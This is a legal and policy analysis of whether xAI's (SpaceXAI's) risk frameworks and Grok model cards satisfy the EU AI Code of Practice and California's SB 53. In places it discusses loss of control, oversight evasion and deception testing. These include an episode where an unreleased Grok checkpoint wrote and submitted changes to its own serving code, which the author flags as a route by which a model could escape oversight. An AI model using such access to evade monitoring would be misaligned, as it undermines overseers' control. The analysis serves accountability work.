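# Whether xAI's documentation meets EU and California transparency obligations

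## Which rules bind xAI, and what has it published?

xAI is the American company behind Grok, a family of large language models that people use as a chatbot, on the social network X and as a tool for writing software. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023. Companies that build models this capable now have legal duties to explain how they test for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or with cyberattacks, and how they limit them. Two sets of rules matter most for xAI. One is the European Union's AI Act, together with a voluntary code of practice. The other is a California statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which most people call by its bill number, SB 53. On its side xAI has published a risk framework, which is a standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks, and a series of model cards, each of which sets out one model's uses, test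 results and safeguards.

### The company

Musk announced on 2 February 2026 that SpaceX had acquired xAI (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). The combined company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in June, and xAI was renamed SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). By then the group had also bought Cursor, a coding-tool startup that helped train Grok 4.5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered that model's launch on 8 July.

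The legal entity is harder to identify. Under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), consumers in April 2026 contracted with X.AI LLC, a Nevada company. A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, describes SpaceXAI as a trading name of XAI LLC. But SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated the same day, lists the provider as SpacexAI LLC, "formerly known as xAI LLC", which would make it a new registered name and not just a trading name. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), of 27 October, names the contracting party as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, also a Nevada company, with its main office in Austin, Texas. These are most likely successive names for one company. If so, the changes matter little, because the duties fall on whoever trained a model or put it on the market.

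### The two regimes

The AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence, treats Grok as a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. It places duties on the "provider" that brings such a model to the European market. xAI is a provider, since its training summary gives 12 August 2026 as the date Grok 4.6 is placed on the EU market and names an authorised representative in Tallinn, Estonia. Article 53 requires every provider to produce technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

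Those articles are short and general. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, turns them into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must prove compliance another way. The Code has three chapters. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) matches the transparency and copyright chapters to Article 53 and the safety and security chapter to Article 55.

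The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI appears separately below the list because it signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission notes that xAI will have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". Consistent with this, xAI ticked "No" in its training summary when asked whether it had signed a code with commitments on copyright opt-outs.

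All of SB 53 is mandatory for developers within its scope. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

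The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a policy think tank's explainer, describes the law's duties for two classes of company. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally.

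### Does xAI fall within their scope?

Both regimes classify models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The AI Act presumes systemic risk once that total passes 10^25, though a provider can contest the presumption. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. xAI made Grok 4.6 by training Grok 4.5 further, so the operations from both stages count towards Grok 4.6's total.

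A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model above California's compute threshold. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither test depends on where the company has its head office, so xAI's Austin address does not affect its status.

xAI gives no count of operations where the Grok 4.6 card describes the model's training, and none in the training summary. A rough estimate is still possible. The usual rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens, or word fragments, in its training data, and multiplies the result by six. xAI describes Grok 4.6 as part of a "1.5T-scale" family, presumably 1.5 trillion parameters, and reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The real number of tokens could be a good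 deal larger. For its models up to Grok 4.1, xAI (2025) gave a range of "trillions to tens of trillions" in a data disclosure attached to its framework.

*SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) describes Grok 4.5 as a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token. Only those parameters count in the calculation. xAI does not state their share of the total in the Grok 4.6 card's account of training, so the table covers two cases, one counting all the parameters and the other a tenth of them.

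| Parameters at work on each token | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.5 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| One tenth, 150 billion | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |

These estimates are uncertain because the tenth and the 30 trillion are both guesses. All four results are also too low even if their assumptions are right, because they leave out images, audio, video and the reinforcement learning that came after the main run. With that correction, the European presumption very probably covers Grok 4.6. Only one of the four cases crosses California's threshold, and the first row is unrealistic for a mixture-of-experts model. Musk has put Grok 4.7 at 2.1 trillion parameters, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*, which would raise every figure in the table by 40 per cent if everything else stayed the same.

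xAI's own conduct is better evidence than this arithmetic. In its framework of December 2025 the company states that the document complies with SB 53, and only a large frontier developer has to publish such a framework. Likewise, the safety and security chapter that it signed is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. Neither step is a formal admission, but a company that thought itself out of scope would have had little reason to take either. One uncertainty remains under the California statute. A single model above 10^26 is enough to make xAI a frontier developer, whereas the duty to publish a transparency report arises model by model. xAI could in principle argue that a particular Grok release fell below the line and needed no report.

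The answer is clearer on revenue, although the most specific figures are for 2026. Park, writing for the trade news site Forkast, puts xAI's income from renting out computing power at $920 million a month from Google and roughly $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic. Either contract would pass $500 million in its first month, and a full year of both would bring in about $26 billion. Park cites no filing for these amounts, so they should be treated with some caution. Revenue for 2026 also settles xAI's status only in 2027, since its status during 2026 depends on what it and its affiliates earned in 2025.

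For that year, the case depends on the revenue of xAI's affiliates. Berg reported that, at the time of the purchase, SpaceX was planning a share offering that would value it at more than $1 trillion. A rocket and satellite business of that size is very unlikely to take in less than half a billion dollars a year. Musk ran both companies in 2025, and companies under common control are ordinarily considered affiliates, even though SpaceX did not yet own xAI. The conclusion that xAI is a large frontier developer is therefore firm, although the exact revenue is uncertain. SpaceX's accounts as a listed company could supply the figure.

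### Publishing and reporting

The two regimes differ most in who can read the required documents. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish. A large frontier developer must make its framework and transparency reports public, apart from redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Anyone can check these documents against the statute for omissions, and outsiders would know if xAI released a new frontier model without publishing a report on it.

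The Code's safety and security chapter mainly requires signatories to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Each signatory must send the AI Office its framework and, for each model, a Model Report on systemic risks. At most, it has to publish summaries, and only where they help assess or reduce the risks. xAI's website doesn't show whether the company sent the AI Office a thorough Model Report on Grok 4.6, a thin one, or none, so the lack of a public Model Report is not evidence of a breach.

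This division has exceptions. In California, incident reports and summaries of risk assessments covering internal use of models go to Cal OES, out of public view. In Europe, xAI must publish a summary of training content. That duty comes from Article 53 itself, so xAI cannot avoid it by leaving chapters of the Code unsigned. Published documents can show that xAI's framework describes a procedure for testing models before release, but not that its staff followed the procedure for a given model.

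### What xAI has published

Grok 4 came out in July 2025 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. A card for it existed by that November, when xAI referred to it in the card for the next model. On xAI's *Trust & Safety* page the company now promises detailed cards "for each of our frontier models". The main documents since then, by date, are these:

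- **17 November 2025:** xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which predates SB 53's entry into force and follows an older document, the Risk Management Framework.
- **30 December 2025:** the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, two days before SB 53 took effect.
- **7 April 2026:** xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a model card under another name.
- **30 June 2026:** a rewritten Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, from xAI (2026).
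- **14 July 2026:** SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), six days after the model's launch, with a revision on 20 July.
- **12 August 2026:** the Grok 4.6 card, with a revision on 17 August, and the second version of the training summary, which covers Grok 4.5 and 4.6 together.

The two frameworks have the same title but refer to different laws. xAI declares compliance with SB 53 in the December version and quotes the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. The June version takes its four risk domains from the Code, which it credits in footnotes, and does not mention SB 53. The Trust & Safety page refers to a single framework, so the June version presumably replaces the December one in both California and Europe.

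The sequence also includes Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* page gives a release date of 27 May 2026, and its model card link leads to Google's own catalogue, Model Garden. Grok 4.7 followed Grok 4.6, and Musk had announced it for about 12 September. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* says that Cursor and xAI jointly trained the model on a new, larger base, and refers readers to an official model card with capability benchmarks and safeguard evaluations.

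## Does xAI's risk framework contain what California requires?

xAI's current framework adequately covers about half of the subjects on California's list. It covers most of the rest in general terms and omits one, the use of outside assessors. The framework took effect on 30 June 2026 and is less specific about tests and limits than the version it replaced. SB 53 requires a company to publicly justify such a change, and no justification from xAI is easy to find.

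### The ten elements

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. Because the developer must comply with its framework, its own description becomes a legal duty. The Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which created the section, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that breaks its own framework. Davis Polk, a law firm, calls this "an additional source of compliance risk". A company can therefore lower its legal exposure by writing less, or by writing "may" instead of "will".

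These rules appear to apply to xAI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts estimated recent xAI models to be among the few above California's compute threshold.

The table compares the ten elements with xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). "Present" means xAI describes a recognisable practice. "Thin" means xAI mentions the subject without explaining its practice.

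| Element in the statute | What xAI writes in the June 2026 framework | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| National and international standards, industry best practice | Refers to the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and to ISO/IEC 42001; considers both in annual reviews | Present |
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Mentions thresholds and "risk tiers" and how it weighs the evidence, but gives no tier or figure | Thin |
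| Mitigations based on the assessments | Safety training, standing instructions to the model, filters; may restrict features or users | Present |
| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Makes evaluation a condition of public release; covers internal use only in the phrase "use of the model" | Present for release, thin for internal use |
| Third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Nothing on outside assessors of catastrophic risk | Absent |
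| Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures | Will review the framework "periodically"; gives no test for a substantial modification | Thin |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Encryption, role-based access, real-time monitoring, a NIST security standard | Present |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Monitoring channels, suspension of accounts, shutdown, later review, reports to authorities | Present |
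| Internal governance to ensure implementation | Two sentences on governance structures and legal reviews | Thin |
| Risk from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight | May re-evaluate a model if its integration into xAI's systems materially raises risk | Thin |

Third parties are marked "absent" even though the June text mentions outsiders. xAI refers to SOC 2 Type II evaluations, which are independent audits of a company's security controls, and lists expert interviews and panels among its ways of gathering information. Neither involves an outsider testing whether Grok could help to cause a catastrophe. xAI does use such testers. In its card for Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI reports that it gave third-party evaluators an unrestricted version of the model and that they corroborated its own results on cyber capabilities. xAI could therefore fill this gap by describing something it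 already does.

xAI's framework also gives little detail on how it will be updated. It lists events that may prompt a new evaluation of a model, such as the release of an updated version or a serious incident, but not events that would prompt a revision of the framework itself. The statute requires a developer to explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. xAI states no test for this, so nobody outside the company can tell which of Grok 4.3, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, all released within months of one another, it regards as substantially modified.

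xAI also does not address every kind of risk that SB 53 covers. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and crimes such as extortion or theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. In June, xAI described its cyber work as focused on models acting "in concert with human actors". Its section on loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, comes closer to SB 53's definition, but xAI does not discuss a model that carries out extortion or theft by itself.

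### The two limits that xAI removed

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, contained two numerical conditions for deploying a system. The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, on an internal benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It also needed a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Neither condition appears in the June version.

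The MASK limit was very loose, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 trials would have passed. Both limits date from xAI's earlier Risk Management Framework of 2025, and critics objected to them then. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch newsletter, argues persuasively that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that a powerful model acts on aims its makers did not intend. The limit on restricted queries was more useful because an answer rate, though a crude measure, helps show whether a public chatbot gives out help with weapons.

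Neither number fitted the statute well. California asks for thresholds that help to identify whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The answer rate shows how well safeguards hold, and MASK measures honesty, so a model with expert knowledge of dangerous viruses could pass both. In December xAI did name tests of dangerous knowledge and skill:

- the Virology Capabilities Test, on practical laboratory problems
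- WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons
- BioLP-bench, which asks a model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol
- Cybench, a collection of 40 professional-level hacking challenges

It set no limit for any of them and wrote only that it planned to add more thresholds. The December version itself contained little on this element.

The removal still matters, because the Attorney General can check whether a company has met a published numerical limit. From 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, until xAI replaced the framework, the company had a legal duty to meet both limits, though it had left room for exceptions by writing in December that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. In June, xAI changed the condition to require that each risk, and the overall risk, be "acceptable" after a margin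 of safety, but it does not define "acceptable". A breach of such a standard would be hard to prove except in an extreme case.

xAI also refers elsewhere to thresholds that it has not published. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI states that the model "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge", meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, and cites the June framework as the document that defines them. No such definition appears there. The December limits do not explain the statement either, because xAI had set none for tests of knowledge.

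xAI may have thresholds that it hasn't published. It writes in its June framework that it reviews "risk tiers" for each category of risk, a term that the EU Code also uses. SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets, among other reasons. But the developer must describe and justify the redactions in the published version, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. The June framework contains no such description. If the thresholds don't exist, the statement in the model card could fall under SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and a loosely worded sentence in a model card might well qualify.

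### Other changes between December and June

The June framework omits much of the December version's detail on biological and chemical weapons. The December version described the stages through which a malicious actor might develop a biological weapon and listed the steps at which xAI would restrict Grok's help, including planning, evading supply controls and obtaining dangerous materials. It credited experts at SecureBio, NIST, the research organisation RAND and the engineering-biology consortium EBRC with helping to identify those steps. The June version keeps the general idea of blocking "bottlenecks" in a weapons project, but it lists none, credits nobody and omits all the tests named in December.

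The June wording is also weaker in places. On weapons risks, xAI wrote in December that it "utilizes" public benchmarks, but in June that it "may utilize" public and internal ones. The wording on loss of control became stronger. xAI wrote in December that it "may use" benchmarks, and in June that it uses a set of them.

xAI revised its view of the danger from cyberattacks. In December it relied on independent assessments that placed its models below a human professional in offensive skill, so it depended on its basic policy of refusing harmful requests. By June it wrote that frontier models working as agents could already give attackers "meaningful uplift". It now describes testing models in agentic settings and against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), as well as using filters and monitoring live use. This is a sensible response to stronger models, and xAI could have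 published it as a good reason for a new framework.

Some of the June text is better than what it replaced:

- **Assessment:** xAI now undertakes to carry out a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and sets out a sequence for it, from gathering background information and testing the model to estimating the probability and severity of harm.
- **Release:** the passage on benefits outweighing the risks found by a benchmark is gone, and xAI writes that it will proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable.
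- **Security:** in December xAI aimed to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. In June it promises a documented security goal that also covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers. That fits the statute better, since California asks about unauthorised transfer by both internal and external parties.

The governance provisions, by contrast, became less detailed. In the December version, xAI assigned each risk to a "risk owner", who was also responsible for periodic audits to enforce the framework. Employees could anonymously report concerns about non-adherence, with protection from retaliation. The June version still mentions risk owners in the section on incidents, but it omits the audits and the reporting channel. In the governance section, xAI now states only that it has structures designed to meet legal requirements and implement the framework, and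 that its practices include managing risk throughout a model's life and ongoing legal and compliance reviews. The section does not identify who can stop a release or who checks that staff follow the procedure.

Employees still have legal protection, because SB 53 separately requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and forbids retaliation. However, that channel need only serve "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, whereas xAI's December promise was to its employees generally. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. If that is right, a company's willingness to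 hear from all its staff is more important than its brief mention in a policy document would suggest.

### The duty to justify a change

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. When the developer makes a "material modification", it must "clearly and conspicuously" publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Counting from the framework's effective date of 30 June, xAI had until 30 July 2026.

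The statute does not define "material". Correcting typing errors or changing the company's name would not count as a material change. Removing the audits, the outside experts, the review of internal use and the only two numerical conditions for release almost certainly does, since each bears directly on one of the ten elements. The additions on cyber risk and security also suggest that the change is material. A company that presents a document as a substantial improvement can hardly call the changes immaterial.

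xAI gives no reason for the changes in the June framework. The nearest thing is a general remark that it may change its approach as it gains experience and that it expects "significant changes as the capabilities of our models expand". That is a prediction about later versions. It does not explain why a 1-in-20 limit was right in December and unnecessary in June. Its borrowings from the EU Code suggest that xAI rewrote the framework with Europe in mind. That would account for what it added but not for most of what it took out, because nothing in a European document prevents a company from keeping a numerical limit that it has set for itself.

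xAI may have published a separate justification somewhere on its websites, but if so, it is not prominent, and the statute requires conspicuous publication. A page of reasons would have met this duty, because the statute sets no test for how convincing they must be. The missing justification is therefore the clearest apparent breach in xAI's California documents and the easiest to fix.

xAI has one possible way out, which is to argue that the December framework remains in force for California and that the June one serves only the EU. Little supports this. Besides presenting a single framework on its Trust & Safety page, xAI cites the June text in the Grok 4.6 card. The argument would also cost xAI something, because the two limits would then still bind it.

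### Risks from using Grok inside the company

A developer can run a model internally for months before the public sees it. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only by the developer's staff needs no transparency report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, explains that the law covers internal use separately because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, and public reports describe only released models.

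The framework must therefore describe how the company reviews its assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. In December xAI addressed this in one sentence, saying that it reviewed catastrophic risks "like oversight evasion before extensive rollout". It also said it might publish the share of its code or pull requests (proposed code changes that engineers normally review before accepting) generated by its own models. That share would have been a useful measure of how far the company relies on Grok.

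xAI removed both passages in June. It now writes that it will develop, market or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. "Use" and a reference to integrating a model into xAI's systems could both cover use by its own engineers. In discussing loss of control, xAI mentions oversight methods that scale with the model, training against deception, and tests of agents in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. These techniques are relevant, but xAI does not say that it applies them to its own operations, and it does not explain when internal use becomes extensive or who approves it.

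The Grok 4.6 card shows why this is a practical matter. SpaceXAI asked a checkpoint of the model, a version saved earlier in development, to speed up its own inference, the process of running a trained model to produce answers. The checkpoint could experiment freely but had to verify a gain across the whole system before it opened a pull request. In five hours it worked through 297 candidate optimisations, discarded those with no measurable overall benefit, including several that had passed small-scale tests, and opened seven pull requests. Three of its changes are now live in Grok's chat product, where together they speed up prompt processing by 3.1 per cent and answer generation by 1.5 per cent.

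Nothing in this account suggests harm or deception, and faster inference code is very unlikely to cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Still, an unreleased version of a model wrote changes to the software that runs it for the public. Safety filters and monitoring usually operate close to that software, so such access could help a model escape oversight. In its description of the experiment, xAI does not say who reviewed the seven pull requests, what happened to the four that are not in production, or whether anyone assessed catastrophic risk beforehand. A section on internal use ought to settle these points in advance.

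One five-hour experiment may not count as extensive use, which the statute does not define. xAI's wider use of Grok is more likely to count. xAI used Grok 4.5 models to generate worked examples in science, software engineering and office tasks for training Grok 4.6. It also tests how well Grok can automate parts of training and evaluating "new versions of itself", using tasks drawn from its engineers' daily work, such as debugging training infrastructure and auditing training data. Grok 4.6 scored 61.1 per cent on that test.

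Besides describing its approach, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the agency another reasonable schedule in writing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for submitting them. On the default schedule, a developer that assesses this risk regularly would have sent about three summaries by early December 2026.

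The public cannot find out whether xAI has sent any summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests and restricts them to officials with a specific need to know. The annual report that Cal OES must produce from January 2027 will cover critical safety incidents and need not mention internal-use assessments, even in aggregate. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and required confidential summaries instead.

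A company must summarise "any assessment", so one that carries out none has nothing to send. The framework should prevent this, because the company must describe in it how it assesses internal risk and then follow that description. But xAI's June description is so general that even Cal OES would struggle to tell whether a missing summary meant that xAI had broken a commitment or had never made one.

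### The best case for xAI

xAI can point first to the statute's main verb. A framework must describe how a developer "approaches" each subject, and SB 53 does not prescribe a level of detail, a list of tests or a maximum acceptable risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". On that reading a developer with modest practices complies by describing them honestly, and brevity is no offence.

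The bill's history also supports xAI's position. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 requires less information in frameworks and reports than SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and drops requirements to disclose testing. A court might hesitate to interpret the law's language on thresholds as requiring the sort of detail that its drafters removed. The statute also doesn't require a company to mention SB 53 by name, so the missing declaration of compliance is not a breach.

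*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make in carrying out the law. A company can reasonably complain if the state penalises it for missing a standard that nobody has set. The state may soon clarify what it expects, since *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a press release of 18 November 2026, announces next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight".

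These are good arguments that xAI's brief coverage of some elements is enough. The two sentences on governance are probably sufficient, and the passages on internal use may be too, if a court accepts that "use of the model" includes use by staff. Thresholds are a closer question. The committee analysis that supports xAI on the level of detail also describes this element as including "the capability thresholds the developer will use", which is hard to reconcile with a document that gives none. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Its findings state that not all developers report consistently and sufficiently, and a framework that mentions thresholds without stating them does little to address that.

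The arguments fail where xAI wrote nothing. A developer must describe its approach to "all of the following", so it cannot skip a subject, even if a general description of the others is enough. The committee said developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks, so xAI could lawfully have written that it uses outside assessors only occasionally, or never. It could also have given any honest test for deciding when a modified Grok needs a new report. The duty to justify a material change is separate, because it does not depend on how much detail a framework needs. xAI could fix these three problems by publishing a few paragraphs, without changing how it tests or releases Grok.

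## Does the framework do what the EU Code asks?

xAI's June framework only partly meets the EU Code's safety and security chapter. It follows the chapter's outline and much of its wording, and it describes safeguards against misuse reasonably well. But it leaves out most of the decisions that companies are expected to make for themselves under the Code, most importantly the capability levels at which a risk would become unacceptable. xAI may have set these out in a fuller version for the AI Office, which would explain many of the gaps, but not all.

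The chapter has ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the full text online. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Because the Code is voluntary, a signatory that falls short has not automatically broken the AI Act, but it loses the simplest way to prove compliance. Until 2 August 2026, the European Commission treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith, according to its FAQ. xAI's framework took effect about five weeks before that allowance ended.

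### What a framework must contain

Measure 1.1 calls for a "high-level description" of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. This helps xAI, because a general account is enough for many subjects. But the measure also lists specific items to include, and xAI's document has few of them.

| Contents listed in Measure 1.1 | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|
| Trigger points for lighter tests, with reasons | Lists four, without reasons |
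| Criteria for accepting a risk, including risk tiers, with reasons | Mentions tiers, defines none |
| Safeguards needed at each tier | None |
| Forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | None |
| Whether outside actors, such as governments, influence decisions to proceed | Not addressed |
| Who is responsible for systemic risk | Mentions "risk owners" |
| How the company updates and approves the framework | Promises a periodic review |

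A trigger point is a moment when a company runs a quick round of tests, short of a full assessment. The Code suggests tying these points to measures such as elapsed time, training compute or stages of development, so that a company can notice a dangerous ability while it is still building the model. xAI lists the release of an updated model, a serious incident, a riskier use or integration, and any reason to think that the risks are no longer acceptable. These resemble the grounds in Measure 7.6 for updating the report on an existing model, and none is tied to a stage of training. xAI writes that it applies its risk process to "various checkpoints" as appropriate, so it may well test unfinished models, but it doesn't say when. It also says only that it "may" run the quick tests, whereas signatories of the Code commit to running them.

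xAI promises at least one full assessment a year. The Code requires one before a model goes on the market and another whenever the company has to update its Model Report. For a company's most capable models, that means every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. xAI meets the first requirement by making evaluation a condition of release. Its yearly minimum is too infrequent for the second, although at its recent pace, new releases would probably require assessments more than once a year anyway.

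Measure 1.3 requires every update to include a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The June document has only the date. California separately requires a published justification for material changes, so one page of explanation could meet both requirements.

xAI might answer that it wrote the December framework for California, which would make the June one its first under the Code, with no earlier version to log. That answer creates a different problem. Measure 1.1 requires a company to have approved its framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market, and xAI released Grok 4.20 in April. If it offered that model in Europe, it did so without a framework written for the Code. The Commission's first-year leniency would probably have covered the lapse.

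### Identifying and analysing the risks

Measure 2.1 requires a company to compile its own list of systemic risks from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company must also include the four risks specified in Appendix 1.4 of the Code: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

xAI mentions all five types and describes the Code's steps for compiling a list. It then writes that "early analysis" has established four primary domains, which are the Code's four, as a footnote acknowledges. No fifth risk appears. The Code names examples that a company should draw on when it compiles its list, including risks to public mental health and democratic processes, and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. xAI may have considered these and concluded that none was systemic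 for Grok, which the Code allows. Its framework gives no sign of that work, and a reader could take the four domains as the whole result of an analysis that the Code had already done.

xAI's framework resembles the Code most closely in its analysis of each risk. The Code's Commitment 3 has five elements: gathering background information, testing the model, modelling how harm could come about, estimating its probability and severity, and monitoring the model after release. xAI lists the same five in the same order. The Code offers eight example methods for gathering background information and eight for testing, and xAI reproduces both lists in full and in order. For monitoring, it uses four of the Code's eleven examples and keeps the brackets around "(anonymous)" and "(serious)".

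The Code presents these lists as options from which a company chooses what suits its model, so a company that repeats a whole list has not disclosed what it chose. Human uplift studies, for instance, are slow and expensive experiments that measure whether people do better at a dangerous task with a model's help. xAI says its evaluations "may include" them, so a reader cannot tell whether it has ever run one. Likewise, Measure 3.4 asks for estimates in a definite form, such as a score of "moderate" or "critical", or a grid of probability against impact. xAI says that it estimates probability and severity, but does not say in what form.

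Since Measure 1.1 requires only a high-level description, xAI probably meets the Code's literal requirements on most of these steps. The framework is more informative where xAI uses its own words. In the case of cyberattacks, for example, xAI describes testing Grok against both public and unpublished jailbreaks.

xAI covers harmful manipulation in much less detail than the other three risk domains. It names the risk in the introduction and again when listing the four domains, but gives only the other three their own subsections. The later passages on reducing risk cover malicious use and loss of control, with nothing specific to manipulation. The Code defines this risk as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, especially over long conversations or where people don't notice. xAI's definition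 is one sentence about highly manipulative models being misused to cause large-scale harm.

The closest xAI comes to testing for manipulation is its work on deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. xAI places this work under loss of control, and it covers only part of the problem. A model that never lies to its user can still write thousands of personalised propaganda messages if that user asks for them. This gap is hard to understand because xAI's chatbot operates on a social network.

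### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1, which is central to the Code's approach, requires a company to define measurable risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. The tiers must be based on model capabilities, and at least one must be above the model's current level. A company may use a different kind of criterion only for other risks, and only if tiers are unsuitable.

Suppose a company's first tier for biology covers models that can explain published laboratory methods, and its second covers models that let a novice complete a dangerous procedure they would otherwise fail. Each tier has a test and a score. If the company's model is in the first tier, it can say in advance which safeguards the second would require, forecast when a model might reach that tier, and stop short of the threshold to allow for errors in testing. Without tiers, the company would have no defined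 threshold on which to base these steps.

xAI mentions tiers without stating any, and it does not indicate which one Grok has reached. Its method of applying a threshold is sensible, since it also considers attacks by human experts and the reliability of the tests. But on the published text, the missing tiers are its clearest departure from the Code.

xAI's unfamiliarity with the format is unlikely to be the reason. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put a template for such a framework into the public domain seven months before xAI's June version. METR based the template mainly on the Code and included a separate section on risk tiers, but warned that it might not be fully compliant.

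Restoring the two limits from xAI's December framework would not solve the problem either, because neither measured what Grok is capable of. The Code requires a company to base its tiers on capabilities, though it may also include tendencies, such as lying under pressure.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, gave xAI a D for its safety frameworks. It called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about release. That criticism was somewhat harsh, since the December limits were conditions of deployment. The index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it did not cover the current framework. xAI's June promise to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable links risk to release more firmly, but it includes no threshold that outsiders could apply.

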